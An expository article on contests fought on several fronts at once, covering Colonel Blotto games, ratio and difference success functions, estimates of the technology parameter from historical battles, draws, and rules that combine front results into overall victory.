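# Contests fought on several fronts at once: how front results combine into victory, draw or defeat

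## What a contest on several fronts is

A contest on several fronts is a conflict in which two sides fight several separate battles at the same time, and the combined results decide who wins overall. In Spain between 1808 and 1814, for example, Napoleon's armies fought Spanish and British regular troops while guerrillas harassed French supply lines. A French commander had to decide how many of his soldiers to send against the regulars and how many to keep guarding the roads. Extra soldiers helped much more in a pitched battle than against guerrillas, who avoided open combat.

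In business, a small firm competing with a large one can spend its money on conventional advertising, where the bigger budget tends to win, or on cheap methods such as viral videos and word of mouth. *Contests in two fronts* (de Miguel-Arribas, Morón-Vidal and colleagues, 2023) uses the same equations to model the military and commercial cases. In both, two rivals must divide their resources between a front that requires a lot of them and one that requires few.

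Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, trace the study of these contests to a problem that the French mathematician Émile Borel posed in 1921, now called the Colonel Blotto game. Two players each divide a fixed force over several battlefields without seeing the other's division, and whoever sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it. Economists have since applied the idea to patent races, the defence of computer networks and American presidential campaigns, in which every state is a front. Many papers still call a front a "battlefield".

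### The ratio success function

A success function is a formula that gives each side's chance of winning a front from what both sides commit there. A widely used one comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who studied competition for political favours. If one side commits x to a front and the other commits y, the side with x wins with probability

x^γ / (x^γ + y^γ)

and its opponent wins otherwise. The exponent γ (gamma) is the technology parameter. It is a property of the front, and neither side chooses it. The higher it is, the more an advantage in resources counts. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, writes it as m, calls it the "mass effect parameter", and puts the same relation in terms of odds: the odds of winning are the ratio of the two forces raised to the power γ. A side with twice its opponent's resources therefore has odds of 2 to 1 when γ is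 1, of 4 to 1 when γ is 2, and of 32 to 1 when γ is 5. The table turns such odds into chances of winning for the side with more resources.

| γ | 10% more resources | Twice the resources | Ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.512 | 0.586 | 0.760 |
| 1 | 0.524 | 0.667 | 0.909 |
| 2 | 0.548 | 0.800 | 0.990 |
| 5 | 0.617 | 0.970 | above 0.999 |

Only the ratio of forces matters here. If both sides multiply their commitments by the same number, that number cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction, so 200,000 soldiers against 100,000 have the same chance as 20 against 10. An analyst can therefore set the stronger side's total to 1 and describe the weaker side by the resource ratio r, the weaker side's total divided by the stronger side's. This scaling property is also a substantive assumption about fighting, and some other success functions drop it.

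As γ rises without limit, the larger force's chance of winning approaches 1, however small its lead. The chance rises slowly when the sides are close, so a 10% advantage gives a chance of 0.617 at γ = 5 and only 0.992 at γ = 50. Hirshleifer points out that Frederick Lanchester's 1916 equations of combat belong at this extreme, since the larger force (after an adjustment for fighting quality) always wins in them. A front of this kind is an auction front, because the highest bid wins it. A front with γ = 1 is a lottery front, where each unit of resources works like one ticket in a draw. When γ is close to zero, the front is nearly a coin toss as long as both sides commit some resources.

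The parameter also determines how much each extra unit of resources adds to the chance of winning. When γ is 1 or less, each unit adds less than the one before it. When γ is above 1, each unit adds more than the one before it until the side's chance of winning reaches (γ − 1)/(2γ), by Hirshleifer's formula, and less after that. This threshold is 0.25 for γ = 2 and 0.4 for γ = 5. A very small force therefore does badly on fronts where γ is above 1. A side with a tenth of its opponent's force wins about 24 times in 100 when γ is 0.5, but only about once in 100 when γ is 2.

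If only one side commits force to a front, it wins that front for certain, however small the force and whatever the value of γ. If neither side does, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the analyst has to add a convention. For lottery fronts, Kovenock and Roberson give each side a chance of one half.

Some authors read the fraction as a share of the prize instead of a probability. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an overview of Colonel Blotto games, mentions market competition, where rivals divide the prize. For a single front and a side that cares only about its average result, the two readings lead to the same decisions. They are no longer equivalent once overall victory depends on which fronts a side has won, because a 60% share of a front does not count as a win. From here on, the fraction is a probability.

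### Rich-rewarding and poor-rewarding fronts

The case where the resources themselves are the prize shows why γ = 1 is a boundary. In *The Strategy of Conquest*, Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2017) study rulers who fight for each other's kingdoms. A ruler with resources x who fights a ruler with resources y ends up with either x + y or nothing. The first ruler's average, or expected, holding after the fight is the chance of winning times x + y. That ruler gains on average by fighting if this exceeds x.

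With the ratio success function, the condition for the ruler with x to gain is

x^γ (x + y) > x (x^γ + y^γ)

which simplifies to x^(γ−1) > y^(γ−1). If x is the larger amount, that holds when γ is above 1 and fails when γ is below 1. At exactly 1 the chance of winning is x/(x + y), the expected holding is x, and neither ruler gains or loses on average. Since the pool is the same size before and after the fight, whatever one side gains in expectation the other side loses.

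Suppose the rulers hold 1 and 0.5, so that the pool is 1.5. At γ = 2 the richer ruler wins with probability 0.8 and can expect 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, a gain of 0.2 from the poorer ruler. At γ = 0.5 the richer ruler's expected holding falls to 0.879, and the poorer ruler's rises from 0.5 to 0.621. Dziubiński and colleagues call a success function rich rewarding when it gives the richer side a reason to fight, and poor rewarding when it gives the poorer side one. The ratio function is rich rewarding when γ is above 1 and poor rewarding when γ is below 1. Even on a poor-rewarding front, the poorer side is more likely to lose. In the example it loses 59 fights in 100, and it gains on average only because it stakes 0.5 to win 1.

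This result assumes that the sides care only about averages and that fighting destroys nothing. Dziubiński and colleagues show that a dislike of risk acts like a cost of conflict, so cautious rulers would both prefer peace at γ = 1. If war destroyed a fifth of the pool, the richer ruler's 1.2 at γ = 2 would fall to 0.96, and the poorer ruler's 0.621 at γ = 0.5 would fall to 0.497. Both are slightly less than the ruler started with, so whether γ is above or below 1 would no longer determine whether a ruler gains by fighting.

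De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues treat conventional war and costly marketing as rich-rewarding, and guerrilla war and cheap marketing as poor-rewarding. This assignment is plausible, but it is a modelling choice, separate from the question of how well evidence supports particular values of γ.

### Fixed budgets and chosen spending

How much a side commits to its fronts depends on whether it could have kept the resources. Under a fixed budget, unused resources are worthless, a condition Kovenock and Roberson call "use-it-or-lose-it". Soldiers already in the field roughly fit this condition, as does campaign money on the eve of an election. A side with a fixed budget has no reason to hold anything back, so its only decision is how to divide its resources among the fronts. A unit sent to one front is still unavailable to the others.

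Under chosen spending, a side can save its resources, so its payoff is its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus what it spends. The survey *The theory of contests* gives this formula for a lottery contest.

The difference can be large. Suppose a stronger side that owns 1 and a weaker side that owns 0.5 compete on a single lottery front for a prize worth 1. If their budgets are fixed, both spend everything, and the stronger side wins with probability 0.667. If they can keep what they do not spend, a side's best reply x to an opponent who spends y is the amount at which spending slightly more raises its chance of winning by the same amount, so y/(x + y)² = 1. This holds for both sides when each spends 0.25. Both can afford that, so each wins with probability one half, despite the stronger side's larger budget. Assuming fixed budgets when the sides can save therefore overstates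 the advantage of wealth.

Budgets also help determine whether several fronts form a single problem. Kovenock and Roberson prove that a side can plan each front independently if its payoff is the total value of the fronts it wins and its costs add up front by front. A fixed budget links the fronts, because a unit used on one is unavailable to the others. The combination rule, which turns the front results into overall victory, draw or defeat, can also link them by making the value of winning one front depend on what happens on another.

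### Pure and mixed equilibrium

Each side's best split depends on the other side's, and neither sees the other's before choosing. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a pair of plans where neither side gains by changing its plan alone. In a pure equilibrium, both plans are fixed. For example, the stronger side might always send 70% to the conventional front and the weaker side a fixed share of its own, with each split the best reply to the other.

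Pure equilibria do not always exist. For example, when two sides with equal budgets compete on three auction fronts of equal value, any fixed split can be beaten. The other side can abandon a front where its opponent has placed forces, spread what it saves over the remaining two, and win both. A side can instead use a mixed strategy, picking its split at random with carefully chosen probabilities so that the opponent cannot predict it. An equilibrium in which at least one side randomises is a mixed equilibrium.

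Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many plans has an equilibrium if players can randomise. This covers forces that come in whole battalions, but budgets that a side can divide without limit allow infinitely many plans and need further argument. Diminishing returns help with this. *Interconnected Contests* (2025) proves that in its model of linked contests with costly effort, a pure equilibrium exists whenever γ is 1 or less.

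Many contests with fixed budgets are also constant-sum, meaning the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same total. If the stronger side expects 60% of the prize, the weaker side expects 40%. Theorists usually state results for the zero-sum case, where the total is zero, but the results carry over because adding a constant to a payoff changes nobody's best plan. When mixed strategies are allowed, such games have what Holzman (2012), in *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games*, calls a value, an amount that one side can guarantee itself and the other can prevent it from exceeding. A side that prepares for the worst case is therefore playing its part of an equilibrium, and all equilibria give the same payoffs. Contests in which the sides choose how much to spend generally lack this property, because the total left to the two sides shrinks as they spend more.

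### A numerical example with two fronts

Suppose the stronger side has a fixed budget of 1 and the weaker side has a fixed budget of 0.5, so r = 0.5. One front is conventional and rich-rewarding (γ = 2), and the other is guerrilla and poor-rewarding (γ = 0.5). Each side divides its whole budget between the fronts without seeing the other's split.

If both sides use the same split, the scaling property gives the chances. Suppose each sends 70% of its force to the conventional front. The forces are then 0.7 and 0.35 on that front, and 0.3 and 0.15 on the guerrilla front. The ratio is 2 to 1 on both, as it would be for any shared split that leaves neither front empty. The stronger side wins the conventional front with probability 0.8 and the guerrilla front with probability 0.586.

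Calculating the chances of the combined results requires an assumption about how the fronts affect each other. De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues treat the fronts as independent, so the chance of winning both is the product of the separate chances. This assumption may not hold in a case like the Spanish war, because guerrillas who cut an army's supplies also weaken it in the field. Under independence, the stronger side wins both fronts with probability 0.469 and loses both with probability 0.083. With probability 0.449, each side wins one front and there is no clear winner.

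A side's chances on each front depend on how both sides split their budgets. If the stronger side puts 0.5 on each front and the weaker side puts 0.25 on each, the weaker side wins the conventional front with probability 0.2 and the guerrilla front with probability 0.414. If the weaker side moves to 0.1 on the conventional front and 0.4 on the guerrilla front, its chances become 0.038 and 0.472, a loss of 16 percentage points on the first and a gain of 6 on the second. The opposite move, to 0.4 and 0.1, gives 0.390 and 0.309, a gain of 19 points and a loss of 11. A low γ protects an outnumbered side, and for the same reason it makes reinforcements less effective.

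## Choosing a success function for each front

Most economists model success on a front with the ratio function, partly because it is convenient. They can also defend it with axioms, and some evidence from battles supports it. The main alternative makes each side's chance of winning depend on the difference between the two forces, and it gives quite different answers for fronts that one side barely defends.

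### Axioms for success functions

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, worked out which formulas satisfy certain axioms, or general properties that a success function might have. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, lists five such properties. The contestants' chances must be probabilities that add up to one. Committing more must raise a contestant's own chance and lower the others'. Contestants who swap commitments must also swap chances (anonymity). Contests among some of the contestants must follow the same rules as contests among all of them. The result between two contestants must not depend on the resources of a third who is not taking part (independence from irrelevant alternatives).

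Together these axioms lead to the formula f(x)/(f(x) + f(y)), where f is an increasing function of a side's own commitment. One more axiom determines f. If that axiom is the scaling property, f(tx)/f(ty) equals f(x)/f(y) for every positive t and every pair of forces x and y, so f(tx)/f(x) depends only on t. The only increasing functions with this property are constant multiples of the powers x^γ. The constant cancels in the formula, which gives the ratio function.

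Suppose instead that adding the same number to both forces never changes the chances. Then f has to be an exponential function, and the side with x wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − y)))

This is the difference function. The positive number k measures how much each unit of advantage counts. *New contest success functions* (2014) describes a family of formulas that lie between the two.

The axioms offer less support in a contest with only two sides. Independence from irrelevant alternatives applies only when there is a third party, and without it many other functions of x/y also satisfy anonymity and the scaling property.

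Assumptions about luck can also justify a success function. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, reviews models in which each side's performance combines its force with a random element, and the better performance wins. If luck multiplies the force, a particular distribution of luck produces the ratio function, and a high γ means that luck matters little. If luck adds to the force, another distribution produces the difference function, and a normal distribution produces the similar probit function. An analyst can choose between these models by considering how luck affects a real front. For example, disease that disables a random share of each army multiplies its force, whereas a random number of late volunteers adds to it.

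An auction front suits cases where luck plays almost no part. Kovenock and Roberson say it can also suit a model that already includes everything that affects the result. The drawback is that the sides generally have to randomise.

### Ratio against difference

Suppose one side sends 100 soldiers to a front and the other sends 50. With γ = 2, the ratio function gives the larger force a 0.8 chance of winning the front. The difference function gives the same chance if k is 0.0277. With these values, the two functions give different chances for almost every other pair of forces.

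| Forces | Ratio function (γ = 2) | Difference function (k = 0.0277) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 against 50 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 1,100 against 1,050 | 0.523 | 0.800 |
| 200 against 100 | 0.800 | 0.941 |
| 100 against 0 | 1.000 | 0.941 |

Adding 1,000 soldiers to each side nearly cancels the advantage of 50 extra soldiers under the ratio function but does not change it under the difference function. Most people would probably expect 50 extra soldiers to matter less among thousands, which counts in favour of the ratio function. But as the last row shows, the ratio function also makes a side that leaves a front empty lose everything there, which does not always happen in real contests.

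Hirshleifer suggests the ratio function for a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information and weapons keep their effectiveness. He considers the difference function better where there are refuges, where information is poor, where the winner becomes tired or distracted, or where finding and seizing everything the loser owned may be too costly.

Hirshleifer's other argument draws on a long-held view among military writers that reinforcements become more and more valuable until the forces are equal, and less valuable after that. The difference function has this shape. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, proves that no smooth function with anonymity and the scaling property can have it. If the chance of winning is g(x/y), anonymity means that g(t) + g(1/t) = 1. Differentiating twice at t = 1 gives g″(1) = −g′(1), which is negative,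 so returns are already diminishing when the forces are equal. An analyst therefore has to give up either the scaling property or this view of reinforcements, unless the function has a kink.

The difference function lacks the scaling property, which makes the analysis harder. The resource ratio r is not enough to describe the two budgets, because budgets of 100 and 50 produce a different contest from budgets of 200 and 100.

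### Peace, submission, insurgency and war

The choice of function matters even more when the sides decide how much to spend. Under the ratio function, two sides that want the same prize never both stay unarmed in equilibrium, because either could then win for certain with the smallest commitment. Under the difference function, a small commitment raises a side's chance of winning only slightly, so both sides staying unarmed can be an equilibrium.

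Ewerhart works out all the equilibria of the difference contest and finds exactly one for each pair of prize values. (Differences in fighting ability and cost can be folded into those values.) An extra unit of force raises the chance of winning by at most k/4, and it costs 1. A side that values the prize at 4/k or less therefore never gains by spending. For k = 0.04, this threshold is 100. There are four types of outcome:

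- **Peace:** Neither side values the prize above the threshold, so neither spends anything.
- **Submission:** The stronger side commits a fixed amount and the weaker side commits nothing. In an example from Hirshleifer, the sides value the prize at 400 and 100. The stronger side spends 65.8 and wins with probability 0.933.
- **Insurgency:** The stronger side commits a fixed amount. The weaker side usually commits nothing but occasionally attacks with a larger force. If the values are 3,000 and 200, Ewerhart's formulas give a standing force of about 125 and an attack of about 169 in 1.5% of cases.
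- **War:** Both sides randomise. This happens, for example, when both value the prize at 200.

If the stronger side comes to value the prize more, insurgent attacks become rarer but no smaller. If weapons become cheaper for the weaker side, it can move from submission to insurgency and then to war. Ewerhart suggests the spread of firearms through the North American fur trade as a possible example, but such examples illustrate the model without testing it.

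The typology depends on how the model represents luck. Ewerhart examines an earlier model by Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale, in which luck is spread evenly over a fixed range. In that model, insurgency occurs only when the weaker side's prize value equals one exact number. The typology also assumes that each side chooses how much to spend in total. A side with a fixed budget may leave one front empty, but only to strengthen another.

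### Measuring γ

Very few researchers have estimated success functions from real fighting. Hwang did so with two sets of battles. For each seventeenth-century battle, Hwang chose at random whether to record the result from the winner's side or the loser's. Hwang then estimated how the odds of winning varied with the ratio of forces, allowing for differences between armies and wars.

| Sample | Measure of force | γ (standard error) | Chance with twice the force |
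|---|---|---|---|
| 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe | Number of soldiers | 0.70 (0.12) | 0.62 |
| 188 engagements in the Second World War | Rated combat power | 3.42 (0.68) | 0.91 |

Hwang also compared the formulas on the seventeenth-century data, and the ratio function fitted the results clearly better than the difference function. Hwang then fitted a more general formula, in which a parameter of 0 gives the difference function and 1 gives the ratio function, and estimated the parameter at 1.13 with a standard error of 0.22. The same comparison isn't possible with the wartime data because they contain only ratios.

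The seventeenth-century estimate is a reason not to treat every conventional front as rich-rewarding. It comes from pitched battles, yet even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, 0.94, is below 1. The value of 2 in the two-front example lies between Hwang's two estimates, but neither sample supports it directly.

One possible reason for the gap is a real change in how armies fight. In Lanchester's equations of combat, when all soldiers can fire at any enemy, each side's losses are proportional to the number of its opponents, and fighting strength grows with the square of an army's size. When soldiers cannot find or concentrate on their targets, as in guerrilla fighting, strength grows only in proportion to size. An army half the size of its opponent then needs soldiers twice as effective to match it, compared with four times under the square law. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons, in *Lanchester's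 attrition models and fights among social animals*, adapt these equations to animals and allow for cases between the two laws.

But the two samples also measure different things. The first uses head counts, which leave out training, leadership and terrain, and the second uses combat power, a rating of a force's strength. Leaving out those factors tends to make numbers look less important than they are, which would lower the first estimate. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, warn that the historians who compiled the main battle database knew who had won when they rated qualities such as morale. That could make some ratings too good at predicting results, although Jia and Skaperdas cite a check by Dan Reiter and Allan Stam that found little sign of severe bias.

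Estimating γ is also difficult because attackers often bring extra troops to overcome a strong defensive position. An analyst can allow for this by multiplying the defender's term in the ratio function by a constant. With γ = 2, a constant of 4 gives a defending force of 50 the same chance of winning as an attacking force of 100. Without this constant, the large attacking forces that failed to win would make the estimate of γ too low.

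Jia and Skaperdas also describe a study by Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt of battles from 1600 onwards. Raising the ratio of attackers to defenders by 1 increased the attacker's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, while an advantage in leadership increased it by about 45. Rotte and Schmidt's model has a different form, so these figures are not estimates of γ, but they suggest that a formula based on troop numbers alone omits much of what decides a battle.

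A front may also last much longer than a battle. Suppose a front consists of three independent battles, the side that wins at least two of them takes the front, and γ is 0.70 in each battle. A side with twice its opponent's force wins a battle with probability 0.62 and the front with probability 0.68. At that ratio of forces, the whole front behaves like a single fight with γ of about 1.06, which makes it slightly rich-rewarding even though each battle is poor-rewarding.

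Evidence for guerrilla fronts is thinner still. Balcells and Kalyvas (2017), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, found that irregular civil wars last longer than other types and that governments tend to win them. Conventional civil wars more often end in rebel victories. These results do not necessarily contradict the idea that guerrilla fighting protects the weaker side, because rebels who can fight conventionally are probably stronger to begin with, and a side can survive for a long time without winning. The comparison provides no value of γ, so the 0.5 in the two-front example remains an assumption.

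Sport offers cleaner records, but effort is hard to observe. Hao Jia compared three formulas using results from American professional basketball. Jia and colleagues explain that the comparison left out late-season games and games with a lead of at least 20 points after three quarters, because teams may stop trying in them. Jia and Skaperdas report that the probit function fitted best. This result tells an analyst little about γ in a war or an advertising campaign. For most fronts, it is sensible to try a range of values of γ and see whether the conclusion changes.

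### Fronts that end undecided

A siege can drag on without a result, and a patent race can end with no invention. Jia and colleagues describe two ways to include such draws. The economist Pavlo Blavatskyy derived the first from axioms in 2010. It adds a constant s to the bottom of the fraction:

chance of winning = f(x) / (s + f(x) + f(y))

The remaining probability, s/(s + f(x) + f(y)), is the chance of a draw. The constant s acts like the fixed force of a third contestant, nature, and the front is undecided when nature wins. This constant-term formula suits a patent race, where more research by either firm lowers the chance that neither succeeds.

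Jia derived a similar formula from luck, together with an alternative in which a side wins only if its performance exceeds its opponent's by a sufficient margin:

chance of winning = f(x) / (f(x) + c·f(y)), with c above 1

On a single front with γ = 2 and forces of 1 and 0.5, f gives 1 and 0.25. Without draws, the sides win with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. With c = 2, the margin formula gives the stronger side a 0.667 chance of winning and the weaker side 0.111, leaving 0.222 for a draw. The constant-term formula gives the same chance of a draw if s is 0.357, but the sides then win with probabilities 0.622 and 0.156. The odds between them are still 4 to 1, whereas the margin formula raises them to 6 to 1. If both sides double their forces, the margin formula gives the same chances as before, but the constant-term formula cuts the chance of a draw to 0.067.

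Allowing draws quickly increases the number of possible combinations of front results. Two fronts have 4 combinations when each must have a winner and 9 when each can be drawn, while three fronts have 8 and 27. The table shows the stronger side's results in the two-front example, using the margin formula with c = 2 and assuming that both sides use the same split and that the fronts are independent.

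| | Wins guerrilla front | Draws guerrilla front | Loses guerrilla front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins conventional front | 0.276 | 0.216 | 0.174 |
| Draws conventional front | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.058 |
| Loses conventional front | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.029 |

The stronger side's chance of winning both fronts falls from 0.469 to 0.276. In 47% of cases, at least one front is undecided, so the analyst needs to know what each of those combinations is worth.

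### How a wrong choice shows

In this example, counting a draw as half a win would raise the stronger side's calculated chance of winning both fronts from the correct 0.276 to 0.448. This mistake becomes visible when a model predicts many more decisive results than the historical record contains.

An unsuitable ratio function often produces plans that rely on tiny forces. With γ = 0.5, a side with one hundredth of its opponent's force still wins 9% of the time, and a single soldier is certain to capture an empty front. To check for this, an analyst can add a small permanent garrison to each side of every front and solve the problem again. If the recommended split changes sharply, the original split depended on how the formula treats very small forces.

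Mistakes with the difference function often come from units. If an analyst switches to counting soldiers in thousands but doesn't multiply k by 1,000, the function gives almost even odds to 100 soldiers against 50.

Past results can help in choosing between the ratio and difference functions if they cover forces of very different sizes. Under the ratio function, the logarithm of the odds equals γ times the logarithm of x/y, so plotting the first logarithm against the second gives a straight line with slope γ. Under the difference function, plotting the logarithm of the odds against x − y gives a straight line. If all the battles involved armies of similar size, both plots can look straight, and the results then don't show which function fits better.

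## Writing the rule that combines the fronts

In the running example, the stronger side wins both fronts with probability 0.469, only the conventional front with probability 0.331, only the guerrilla front with probability 0.117, and neither with probability 0.083.

The value of these results depends on the combination rule. The table shows, for each of six rules, the stronger side's share of the whole prize after each result and its expected share.

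| Rule | Wins both | Conventional only | Guerrilla only | Wins neither | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, with fronts worth 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.714 |
| Majority, with an equal score split | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Stronger side needs both fronts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Stronger side needs one front | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.917 |
| Weighted threshold, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 |
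| Total victory, or both keep their resources | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.768 |

The forces and the chances on each front are the same in every row, yet the expected share ranges from 0.469 to 0.917. Increasing γ on the conventional front from 2 to 5 would raise the chance of winning both fronts only from 0.469 to 0.568, so a mistake in the rule can easily distort the result more than a mistake in the success function.

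### The main rules and where they apply

Under the sum rule, a side receives the total value of the fronts it wins. The rule suits two firms competing for customers in separate towns, because a customer in one town is worth the same whatever happens in the other.

Under the majority rule, the side that wins more than half of the fronts wins everything. The same election can follow a sum rule for a party that wants as many seats as possible and the majority rule for a party that cares only about forming a government.

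Some contests give the two sides different tasks. The operator of an oil pipeline (the all-needed side) must protect every section, while a saboteur (the one-enough side) needs to break only one. Power grids and computer networks can work the same way. The operator's position gets worse quickly as the number of targets grows. If the results are independent, a defender who holds each of ten targets with probability 0.9 holds all ten with probability 0.349.

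A weighted threshold applies when some fronts count for more than others and a side needs a certain total. In an American presidential election, most states give all their electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 votes. A front's weight can be a poor guide to how much it matters. If three fronts have weights of 3, 2 and 2 and a side needs 4, any two fronts are enough, so all three matter equally. If the weights are 4, 2 and 1 and a side still needs 4, whoever wins the first front wins the contest.

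Some rules don't fit any set of weights. Suppose an army wins by holding both bridges on at least one of two roads. Bridges A and B are on one road, and C and D are on the other. A and B together must reach the threshold, and so must C and D, so the four weights add up to at least twice the threshold. But A and C together must fall short, and so must B and D, so the same four weights must add up to less than twice the threshold. No weights can satisfy both conditions, so the analyst has to list the winning combinations instead.

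De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues use a rule in which a side must win both fronts to win the contest. The winner takes all the resources, 1 + r in total. If each side wins one front, the contest is a draw. In one version, both sides then keep what they had, as after a failed takeover bid or an abandoned invasion. The stronger side keeps 1 out of 1 + r, so the draw value d, its share of the whole prize after a draw, is 1/(1 + r), or 0.667 when r is 0.5. In the other version, each side takes everything that both sides committed to the front it won. The value of a draw then depends on how the sides split their resources between the fronts, so no single d can describe it.

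A prize can also be divided according to the number of fronts each side has won. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) gives the example of two companies that developed competing fighter engines for the US Air Force. The Air Force compared the engines on several criteria and gave General Electric 75% of its 1985 purchase and Pratt & Whitney 25%. It chose this split at its own discretion, so the case only loosely matches a rule with shares set in advance.

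Fan and colleagues also describe a majority rule with a tie margin, under which a narrow win counts as a draw. With five fronts, the two sides could split the prize equally after a 3–2 result, while a 4–1 winner would take all of it. Similarly, in the two-seat districts of Chile's former electoral system, the leading list won both seats only if it had more than twice as many votes as the runner-up. Otherwise, the top two lists won one seat each.

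### Even numbers of fronts

If every front has a winner, one side always wins a majority when the number of fronts is odd. When the number is even, the two sides can tie, so the analyst has to decide what a tie is worth. Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes*, study rules that treat both sides alike and always award the whole prize, so a tie must give each side half.

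With two fronts, this makes majority rule the same as a sum rule in which each front is worth half the prize, but the two rules differ when there are more fronts. Suppose the running example had two conventional and two guerrilla fronts, with the same chances as before. The stronger side would win at least three fronts with probability 0.640 and the weaker side with probability 0.081. They would win two each with probability 0.279, so draws would still be common, but less so than with two fronts.

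Real institutions often break ties in other ways. A motion that needs a majority fails on an equal vote, so its opponents need only half the votes. If a two-front contest worked like this, the side seeking change would have to win both fronts. A 269–269 electoral vote sends the choice of US president to the House of Representatives, which amounts to a further contest with its own rule.

### Kovenock and Roberson's classification

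Kovenock and Roberson put most of these rules into one family, which they call count objectives. Under a count objective, a side's benefit is a function of the total value of the fronts it has won. If the benefit equals that total, the side has a linear count objective, which is the sum rule. If the side receives a fixed prize once the total reaches a critical value, it has a critical-value count objective, which is a weighted threshold.

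When all fronts count equally, the critical value is a number of fronts. Kovenock and Roberson call the objective majoritarian if a side needs more than half of an odd number of fronts, weakest-link if it needs all of them (an all-needed side), and best-shot if it needs only one (a one-enough side). Rules that split the prize according to how many fronts each side wins also belong to the family, because the benefit can rise in several steps.

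The classification describes each side's objective separately, and the two may differ. One party may want as many seats as possible while its rival wants only a majority. Their payoffs then do not sum to a constant, so the analyst cannot rely on results for constant-sum games.

### When each front can be solved alone

Kovenock and Roberson's separation result, which lets a side plan each front alone, needs sum rules and costs that add up front by front. To see why it holds, let v be the value of a front, p the side's chance of winning it, and c the cost of the force it sends there. The side's expected payoff is

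(v₁p₁ − c₁) + (v₂p₂ − c₂) + … + (vₙpₙ − cₙ)

Each bracket depends only on the forces at one front, so the side maximises the total by maximising each bracket separately. This holds even if the fronts are not independent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

For example, suppose two sides with ample resources choose how much to spend on two lottery fronts worth 8 and 4. In equilibrium, each side spends a quarter of a front's value on that front, so each spends 2 on the first and 1 on the second. Adding a third front would change neither amount. If each side had only 2.5 to spend in total, it could not cover the 3 this plan requires.

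A budget is one of several features that link fronts. Another is an investment that strengthens a side on every front, such as a command centre or a new weapons system. The side can't judge whether the investment is worth the cost by looking at only one front. Any rule with a threshold also links the fronts, because the benefit of one more win depends on how many others the side has.

Attitudes to risk can link fronts even under a sum rule. Suppose there are two fronts, each worth 1, and a side values its total winnings at their square root. The first win adds 1 to that value, but the second adds only 0.41. Winning a front therefore matters more to this side if it expects to lose the other.

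Resources sent to one front may also help on another. Advertising on television can make a firm's online advertising more effective, and campaign spending can influence voters in neighbouring districts. *Interconnected Conflict* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Zhou, 2024) studies such spillovers under a sum rule when each side chooses how much to spend and γ is at most 1. It finds that spillovers that are the same for both sides change where the sides spend but not their total spending, their chances of winning each front or their payoffs.

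When two equally matched sides compete on two lottery fronts worth 1 each, without spillovers, each side spends 0.25 on each front. If a quarter of what a side spends on the first front also counts on the second, each side spends 0.333 on the first and 0.167 on the second. Each side still spends 0.5 in total and wins each front half the time.

### The pivot value of a front

When the rule links the fronts, the analyst needs to know how much winning one of them is worth. The pivot value of a front is how much a side's expected overall payoff rises if it wins that front instead of losing it, with its chances on the other fronts unchanged.

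Let p and q be the stronger side's chances of winning the first and second fronts. If the fronts are independent, its expected share of the prize is

pq + d[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

If it wins the first front for certain, p is 1 and this becomes q + d(1 − q). If it loses that front for certain, p is 0 and only dq remains. The difference is the pivot value of the first front:

d + q(1 − 2d)

The pivot value of the second front, derived the same way, is d + p(1 − 2d). The table gives both values for the running example, where the conventional front is the first front.

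| Draw value | Stronger side's task | Conventional front | Guerrilla front |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | Win both fronts | q = 0.586 | p = 0.800 |
| d = 1/2 | Win as many as possible | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| d = 1 | Win at least one front | 1 − q = 0.414 | 1 − p = 0.200 |

When the stronger side must win both fronts, it gains from winning the guerrilla front only if it also wins the conventional one. It usually wins the conventional front, so the guerrilla front has the higher pivot value. When one front is enough, the guerrilla front matters only if the stronger side loses the conventional one, which is unlikely. At d = 1/2, each front is worth half the prize regardless of the result on the other.

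These pivot values are the same for the weaker side, because whatever share one side gains, the other loses. Fan and colleagues, who call the pivot value the "prize spread", show that this holds generally for rules that divide a fixed prize by the number of fronts won. The two sides' values are no longer equal if part of the prize can go to nobody. *Intermediate prizes in multi-dimensional contests* considers a prize that goes only to a contestant who wins every front. Under that rule, the conventional front in the running example would have a pivot value of 0.586 for the stronger side and 0.414 for the weaker side, because each would also need to win the guerrilla front.

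An analyst can use the pivot value to judge where extra resources would help most. If a reinforcement raises the chance of winning one front, the expected payoff rises by that increase times that front's pivot value. *Dividing the Spoils* (2026) uses this relation for majority contests between teams.

The shortcut is less accurate when a side moves a large force from one front to another. In the earlier example, the weaker side moved from an even split to 0.4 on the conventional front and 0.1 on the guerrilla front, which left the stronger side with chances of 0.610 and 0.691. If the stronger side needs both fronts, the estimate based on the original pivot values is that its overall chance falls by 0.027. It actually falls by 0.047, because the pivot values change during the move.

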